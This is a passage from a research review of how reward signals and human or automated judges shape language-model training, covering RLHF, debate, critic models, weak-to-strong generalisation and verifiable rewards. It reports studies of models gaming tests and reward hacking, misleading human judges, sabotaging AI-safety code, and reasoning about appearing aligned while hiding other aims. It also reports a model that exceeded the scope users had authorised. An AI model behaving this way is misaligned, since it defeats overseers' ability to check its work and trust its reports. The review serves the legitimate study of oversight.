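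They then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, but the rerun doesn't isolate the cause. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages, which lacked needed information, and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. So the shortened passages explain why the model failed to learn the task, but something else, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to the decline they saw when reproducing the original experiment. They also did not repeat the tests with human judges, who would be needed to check whether the model was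 getting better at convincing people, as it may have been even if its reward rose while its accuracy stayed flat.

The programming result is less well supported than it first seemed, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it. Between 30% and 35% of the programming problems were cut short in training, and outputs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. Chandna and colleagues report that he argues human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other information to check the arguments against.

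Even so, a model trained against a grader that lacked the passage misled the human judges in Wen and colleagues' study, who had it. A developer could likewise use graders that lack essential information without noticing, especially on a long task where no grader reads everything. How often this happens in well-run training is uncertain.

### Helping people judge

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which people first train a model on tasks they can judge, then use it to help them judge a harder task, and so on. For example, few people would want to read thousands of machine-written novels to train a model to write fiction. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, which are smaller jobs that people can judge. A person would then combine the assistants' findings into an overall verdict on the novel.

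If people forget to check some aspect of the novel, training may change that aspect in any direction. Errors may also build up from one level to the next. If each level spoils 5% of the remaining sound judgements and nothing corrects them, about 60% are still sound after ten levels. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the process can instead correct its own mistakes. In his talk, Leike added that people have to know when to trust an assistant, and that a model might learn which tasks they can't check.

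To test whether an assistant helps people judge answers, researchers need tasks that are hard for the judges but whose answers the researchers know. One approach, sandwiching, uses judges who know less than the model and experts who know more. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, another talk by Leike, points out that this is impossible when no expert knows more than the model. Leike prefers to take a real answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. Some judges see the original and others see the flawed version, with or without the assistant's help, and researchers count how many flaws the judges find. This works even when nobody could have graded the original answer. However, it is hard to plant flaws that resemble the mistakes models make on their own, and an assistant may learn to detect signs that an answer was altered instead of the flaw itself.

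Each of the main remedies below has improved on unaided judgement in at least one experiment. In most of these experiments, the researchers made the judge weak on purpose.

### Using a model as the judge

The cheapest response is to replace human labels with labels from a model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) compared the two. On summarisation, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. When people compared the AI-label and human-label models with each other, they preferred each equally often.

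People could judge these summaries well, so the experiment shows that AI feedback can save money but gives no evidence about work that people can't judge. The same limit applies when Ye and Benton use Claude Opus 4.1 in place of an expert to test whether written critiques save expert time. They can measure how well a smaller model learns to satisfy Claude, but a story or research plan that satisfies Claude may not satisfy the best human experts.

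A model can read faster than any person, and that alone may make it a better judge of a 5,000-token passage than a person with three minutes to judge it. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' errors are becoming more alike as their abilities grow. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions will approve of them, and collecting more labels from that judge won't correct them.

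### Models that point out faults

A critic is a model that looks for faults and describes them to a person, who makes the decision. This relies on a bug in a large program being easier to confirm than to find. Leike's talk reports an early experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. This held for summaries written by people and by models, but the effect was small.

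McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI took this further in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. When the critic was tested on mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, human raters preferred its reviews to those of paid contractors 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training answers that people had rated as flawless.

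The original raters had missed those errors, so this is better evidence than a test with an artificially weakened judge. However, people could still recognize the errors once the critic pointed them out. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. A critic trained to win approval for its critiques may also learn to exaggerate, for the same reasons as any other model.

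A recent example comes from the dispute over Wen and colleagues' code. A commenter on the forum version of the critique asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to look for bugs in the original code. It found the truncated inputs and a few possible errors in the PPO implementation. Experts had missed the truncation through the paper's publication at a major conference. But the commenter already knew about the truncation and had not checked the other bugs. The example suggests that critics have become useful for research code, but it doesn't show how many faults they miss. That number is the important one for alignment, and researchers can measure it only where they already know the faults.

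### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would give the debater with the correct answer an advantage. The judge only has to follow the argument, without solving the problem.

Khan and colleagues had encouraging results with this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used QuALITY, the same dataset as Wen and colleagues, but hid the passage from the judges, while the debaters could read and quote it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. The accuracy of language model judges rose from 48% to 76%.

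Hiding the passage leaves the judge knowing much less, but anybody could close that gap by reading the story. Verified quotations also work much better for questions about a story than for questions about strategy or research taste, where people may agree on the facts but dispute their importance. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) therefore included mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and with letting the judge answer alone.

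Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's side was assigned at random, but consultancy is a weak baseline because nobody argues against a consultant assigned the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on the other tasks, where the judge had the same information but was a weaker reasoner. A quotation can give a judge a missing fact, but hearing two models argue about a proof may do little for a judge who cannot follow it. Judges often lack facts when a task is long and struggle to follow the reasoning when it requires expertise. On this evidence, debate should help more with long tasks than with conceptually hard ones.

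*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It treats supervision as a game between the two and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. A side rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. The paper then estimates how often supervision would succeed if developers used a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next, to oversee a system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for a game about detecting backdoors (hidden malicious functions) in code, and at most 13.5% for the other two games.

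These numbers come from small games and a simplified theory, so they are weak evidence about any real system. They still suggest that a remedy's success depends heavily on the task, and that a supervisor who manages today's models may fail once the gap in ability between them widens. The games also have known outcomes, and no experiment of this kind can use a question beyond all judges, because the researchers could not score the answers.

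### Learning from weak or easy supervision

The remaining possibility is that training may work even though the supervision is poor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having a weak model stand in for people and a strong model for a future system that surpasses them. They trained the weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the strong model on those imperfect labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

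$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the share is one-half.

A student can outperform its teacher in the same way that a model can outperform its individual demonstrators. If the teacher's mistakes look random, the student's most probable answer can still be correct. But if the teacher fails on a recognisable type of question, the student can learn that pattern too, and will then repeat the mistakes with high confidence.

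GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the loss included an extra term that rewarded confident predictions, even where they disagreed with the labels. But reward models trained on ChatGPT comparisons usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because predicting human preferences is the task closest to alignment.

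People could label all these tasks, which were too hard only for the weak model. Burns and colleagues note that the comparison with future systems is imperfect. A strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it was trained on so much human writing. The ability to do these tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit, since pretraining text contains many examples of people doing them.

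Developers might also avoid difficult judgements by supervising easy examples and hoping that the model generalises. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors, so easy data can even be the better choice. However, the researchers could check the answers to the hard questions. Where people cannot, a model trained on easy questions might have learned to satisfy the checker rather than to be correct, and its results on the easy questions would be the same in either case.

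*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without human labels. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, then trains the model on that set. It matched training on correct labels on two tasks, checking solutions to school mathematics problems and a test of common misconceptions. A reward model trained this way to predict which answers were more helpful outperformed one trained on crowd workers' labels.

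One of the tasks was beyond the human judges. Language models can guess a blogger's gender from a post much more accurately than people can, and the new method brought out this ability better than training on people's guesses did, so human labels were clearly limiting the model's performance. However, the method can only bring out a distinction that the model already makes, and a consistent set of labels may represent something other than what developers want. The researchers could check the labels in this experiment because the bloggers had stated their gender, but there is no such record of the best first experiment in a research plan.

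## Do automatic checks remove the need for human judgement?

A program that runs unit tests can grade a million answers overnight, and an answer's confident tone does not affect its grade. Where such a check exists, developers can avoid much of the cost and error of human judges. Training on verifiable rewards has also produced the strongest evidence against a general limit on scalar rewards, because models have learned very hard tasks from little more than pass-or-fail grades.

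### Learning to reason from two rules

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the best-known case. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipped SFT, and trained it directly with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part was an ordinary verifiable reward. For the format part, a program checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

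The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, well above the average human competitor's score. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although the developers had not directly rewarded either habit. The developers did not use learned reward models in this training because they had found that policies exploit them in large-scale runs.

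However, R1-Zero had probably been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed instructions poorly. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. In the table, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. All scores are percentages.

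| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after RL with rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after SFT on broader data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after RL with rule-based and learned rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek's model nearly reached its final mathematics score with rule-based rewards alone. Its score for general answers rose mainly with demonstrations and learned rewards, and the final training stage added 25.5 points. DeepSeek trained the learned rewards on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model and 106,000 answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could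 lead to reward hacking.

Performance on software engineering improved much less. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. The tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Even a reliable check can therefore limit training if it is slow to run, and longer tasks tend to take longer to test.

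### Long and hard tasks in 2026

Models have since become far better at difficult work. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

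Progress on long tasks has been so fast that it is now hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, up from a little over five for Claude Opus 4.5, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

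These results count against the idea that scalar rewards stop working once tasks become long or difficult. However, the developers do not publish how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, and its contribution would be difficult to isolate. For example, the final scores in *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open model for coding agents, reflect many stages of training. The model first learned from 29 trillion tokens, including recordings of agents working on tasks from a pool of more than a million. Post-training then consisted of SFT, reinforcement learning in separate domains, distillation from several teachers, and a step that merged different versions of the model.

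### New abilities or better odds?

Smaller open models allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can compare a trained model with its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, but does not enable it to solve new problems.

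Their evidence rests on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They generate $n$ answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers contains at least one of them:

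$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

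Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
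| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score on new problems rose by only 3.2 points with one attempt per problem and fell by 4.4 points with 256 attempts (pass@256). Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, though a few left pass@256 slightly above the base model's.

The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a Qwen base model found at least one correct answer to 23. Its trained counterpart did so for 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

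The base model may have guessed some of its correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. At least one of the base model's solutions was sound for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics, and for 5 of 6 on AIME. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs (2025)* counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that training does promote correct reasoning by this measure.

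Other experiments support parts of Yue and colleagues' account. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with repeated sampling from the base model, and finds that reinforcement learning eventually solves fewer questions. During training, the model's answers became less varied even on questions it had not solved, so training on some questions apparently reduced the range of answers it tried on others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

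Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion from a 1-billion-parameter model, but their evidence is less clear. The model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already in the model, yet the small rise in pass@256 is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

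Training would be valuable even if it only raised the odds that a single answer is correct. Sampling 256 answers and keeping one that passes requires a reliable check. Without one, a correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use, so it matters a great deal whether the first answer is right.

### Replies from longer and staged training

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that falling pass@256 scores can hide new abilities. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

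$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 when $p$ is close to zero and less than a trillionth when $p$ is one in eight. Training usually samples only 8 or 16 attempts per problem, and most ordinary training goes into problems where at least one of eight attempts succeeds. For these problems, pass@256 is probably already close to 100%, so further training on them can hardly raise the score but can still make the model's answers less varied.

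Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence of real gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks.

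In these updates, every attempt gets a reward of −1, and training makes the sampled mistakes less likely. GRPO in its usual form would give no update. The researchers built this into a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 improved by at most 0.4 points. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method avoids narrowing than that it raises pass@256 by much. Stopping early also helps avoid narrowing. On two harder benchmarks, continuing standard training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

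Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. However, much of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve, so this experiment does not show that rewards alone could do so.

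In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a model learning a new ability from scalar rewards. They invented a programming language for a puzzle in which small factories sort robots by coloured patterns on their tapes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. A pass-or-fail reward taught it nothing, since every attempt failed. They then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions, but the model had improved enough to find one occasionally. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

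The model cannot have learned this language in pretraining, so its solutions were new in a stronger sense than those in the mathematics experiments. It still needed a check that gave partial credit, which is easy to provide for programs with many test cases. In mathematics, a wrong answer usually doesn't show how close the reasoning was to being right. In related tests, what models learned carried over to harder problems of the same kind and to combinations of familiar skills, but much less to problems that required a different type of solution.

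NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports large gains from long training. After about 16,000 GPU-hours on five kinds of task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These figures measure pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so they do not show whether the starting model could have found the answers with more attempts. The run still relied on human judgement. The researchers repeatedly intervened when performance fell or levelled off, and added a penalty after the model began repeating its answers without stopping.

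According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning depends largely on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. On tasks where the model already succeeds, training makes it choose correct answers more reliably, and near the limit it may produce new behaviour. This fits most of the experiments above. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to come from common training methods rather than from scalar rewards in general, though no one has shown that better methods can keep extending a model's range indefinitely. Nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than frontier models.

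### When the tests are wrong

The formula for a human judge's approval, $A = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, also applies when a program does the judging. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct solution and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's solutions are correct, only about 2% of those that pass are wrong. If 1% are correct, about two-thirds of those that pass are wrong, and training will reinforce more mistakes than successes. Tests therefore need to be more accurate for harder tasks.

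In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A test might, for example, call a function by a name that the task never mentions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems with many failures, but it would be about 16% even if every other problem were sound. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

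These faults were in a benchmark whose problems people had already screened. FrontierMath had similar faults, although mathematicians wrote its problems. The update that included Epoch AI's corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Developers probably examine ordinary training problems less closely than well-known benchmarks, because training requires many more problems.

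Automatic screening can also discard useful questions. For its science questions, NVIDIA started from a dataset of 274,000 problems and kept about 25,000. To remove faulty reference answers, the researchers kept only questions on which DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the reference, as judged by GPT-4o. This probably removed many errors, but it also removed questions that R1 had answered wrongly, from which a better model might have learned the most. Identifying which of those questions have correct reference answers takes an expert or a stronger model.

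Even a correct check on the final answer can reward bad reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that must choose the right operation at each step. If the base model already chooses correctly often enough, training leads it to the right procedure. Otherwise, a wrong procedure that sometimes reaches the right answer may earn enough reward that the model learns it instead.

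### Passing the check without doing the task

A capable model may also find ways to pass an automatic check without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. For example, coding agents can often read or change the files around their task, sometimes including the tests. Reward hacking affects evaluations as well as training.

In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and cautioned that the figures were not robust. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if those attempts are left out. On tasks where the checking program's result is the only evidence, someone has to inspect the attempts before choosing among these figures.

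In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating can spread beyond coding tests. They further trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could exploit. One trick was to end the program early with a code that the testing software treats as success.

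When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. The researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning in which it planned to appear aligned while hiding other aims, although nobody had trained it to do this or to sabotage code.

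After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but remained misaligned in many agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat could have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

Three measures worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, for example by penalising it during training, and the second was to make the safety training more varied. The third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other evaluations fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers suggest that a model normally learns in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat weakens this association.

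This last result matters for scalar rewards because training rewarded the same cheating with and without the extra instruction, yet the model generalised from it very differently. A reward records whether an attempt passed, but what the model learns also depends on how it interprets the situation. The experiment shows that faulty checks can do more harm than wasting some training, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and selected vulnerable tasks.

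In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No public evidence ties this behaviour to scalar rewards.

### Tasks without a reliable check

Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take machines beyond human ability at any task that a program can evaluate effectively. They are much less confident about other tasks, such as writing, for which they could not construct a dependable reward. DeepSeek therefore used supervised data from human annotators for such tasks, with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) likewise describes training on verifiable rewards as limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive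 programming, and proposes learning to reason from demonstrations instead.

Many large tasks can be only partly checked by a program. A program can confirm that a new payment system handles a thousand test transactions correctly, but not that its designers thought of every kind of fraud. Lean can check every step of a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim and decide whether the theorem is worth proving. Developers can break a project into parts and automatically check as many as possible, but training will then favour those parts, and people still have to judge whether the whole serves its purpose.

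Automatic checks greatly reduce the need for human judgement but don't remove it. A mathematician can write a problem once and let a program grade millions of attempts, which is far less work than grading each one by hand. But someone still has to decide what to test, notice when the tests are wrong, and look for solutions that pass the tests without doing the task. Mistakes at this stage are serious because training repeats them across every attempt.

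Automatic checks can't easily reduce the human judgement needed for a fuzzy task like the research plan in Ye and Benton's experiments. A program could check that the plan has 1,000 words and that its sample code runs. A team could run the proposed experiment, but that might take months and still wouldn't show whether a different experiment would have taught them more. Expert-written rubrics don't solve this, because there is no known answer to check a model's grades against.

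## Does feedback in words or on single steps work better than one number?

An expert who reads a research plan can explain where it goes wrong, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only a final score. To use more of the expert's knowledge, researchers have trained a grader on written critiques, trained the policy directly on the critiques, or scored single steps or criteria. Several of these methods have outperformed training on a single score. However, some experiments gave the methods they compared the same number of expert judgements, while others gave them equal computation or equal training time, and this choice can affect which method does best.

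### Teaching a grader with written critiques

Ye and Benton used written critiques to improve the graders for short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 on plans. The stand-in wrote a detailed critique of each output, then gave it a mark from 0 to 100. Training directly on these marks raised the average mark by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated those gains as the most that training could achieve.

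In the cheaper methods, a weaker model graded the outputs during training, and the expert's critiques were used to improve this grader. One version did this by changing the grader's prompt. The expert model compared its own assessments of ten outputs with the grader's and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics and combined the three whose marks agreed best with the expert's. They then trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and collected 100 new expert judgements after each round, because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. If the expert's average mark had clearly fallen, they stopped, collected critiques of the latest outputs and wrote new rubrics.

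In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and marks. Graders trained this way were more robust, so the researchers updated them with new critiques at fixed intervals instead of watching for a decline.

| Task and grader | Share of the gain recovered | Reduction in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, unimproved grader | 8% | – |
| Stories, grader with rubrics | up to 35% | 50-fold |
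| Stories, grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80% | up to 20-fold |
| Stories, grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 3-fold |
| Plans, unimproved grader | 39% | – |
| Plans, grader with rubrics | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Plans, fine-tuned grader | 100% | 10-fold |

The unimproved graders had the expert's grading instructions but none of its critiques, though the researchers still used the expert to decide when to stop training. Rubrics did no better than these graders for plans. They helped for stories, but rewriting them after the first update added little. The method also used most of the expert's judgements only as numbers. Each rubric drew on ten critiques, while choosing among the story rubrics took 800 judgements, of which only the scores were used. The 50-fold saving is therefore weak evidence for the value of feedback in words.

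Fine-tuning recovered much more of the gain but needed more data. The largest story dataset began with 20,000 judgements and added 10,000 at each update. At five minutes a story, a human expert would need almost 1,700 hours for the first batch alone. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original policy, only graders that had learned from critiques of later stories, as well as of that policy's stories, could recover the whole gain.

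### Do the words themselves help?

Ye and Benton trained another story grader on the expert's marks alone, using as many judgements as the largest dataset contained. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The grader trained on full critiques was much more robust.

This comparison held the number of expert judgements equal, but the graders also differed in how they produced marks. The one trained on critiques wrote out its reasoning first, while the one trained on marks had an extra output layer that produced a number directly. The grader trained on marks may therefore have done worse because it had no chance to reason. A fairer test would use a grader that reasons first but learns only from marks. Ye and Benton instead gave a grader the critiques without the marks, and it did as well as one that had both. So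 marks add little once critiques are available, but this result doesn't show how well a grader that reasons could do with marks alone.

In all these experiments, the policy still trained on one number per output. Feedback in words improved the source of that number but did not replace the number itself, so it was still hard to identify which part of a story was responsible for its score.

Counting judgements also treats a critique as taking no more effort than a mark. This is reasonable for a language model that writes both anyway, but people usually take much longer to explain a judgement than to make one. If a critique takes six times as long as a mark, a method that needs a tenth as many judgements still takes 60% as much time, and one that needs a third as many takes twice as much. The experiments can't show whether critiques would save people time, because the experts were models. Ye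 and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. In the research task, the expert and the policy were both Claude models, which may have made the expert's judgement easier to learn.

### How good does the grader have to be?

Ye and Benton derive a rough test of whether training against a grader will help. Suppose that one training step changes the probability of each answer in proportion to $A_{\text{pr}}$, the grader's mark minus its average mark for that prompt. The expert's average mark then changes by

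$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)\, A_{\text{pr}}(x, y)\big]$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's mark and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The change is positive if the grader and the expert tend to agree about which answers are better than average.

For example, suppose a policy writes four stories equally often. The expert marks them 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the grader's values of $A_{\text{pr}}$ are −1, 1, −1 and 1. The grader ranks the middle two in the wrong order, but the average product of mark and value is 5, so the expert's average mark rises from 55. Once training has made the first and third stories rare, the average stalls at 60 because the grader gives the other two the same value.

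In the experiments, agreement between grader and expert fell as training went on. The formula also tended to overestimate progress, often predicting an improvement while the expert's marks were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a calculation based on small steps would miss. Measuring the agreement reliably also took about 1,000 expert judgements.

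### Giving the critique to the policy

The simplest way to use a critique is to change the policy's instructions. In GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2026), a language model reflects on feedback about earlier outputs and rewrites the prompt, without changing the policy's weights. Ye and Benton note that such methods sometimes outperform training in far fewer rounds. But when they tried GEPA with budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert judgements, it recovered none of the gain for stories and 25% for plans. The comparison wasn't equal, because the fine-tuned graders had larger budgets. Still, rubrics recovered 35% of the gain for stories with about 3,000 judgements, which suggests that better instructions alone were not enough for the small model.

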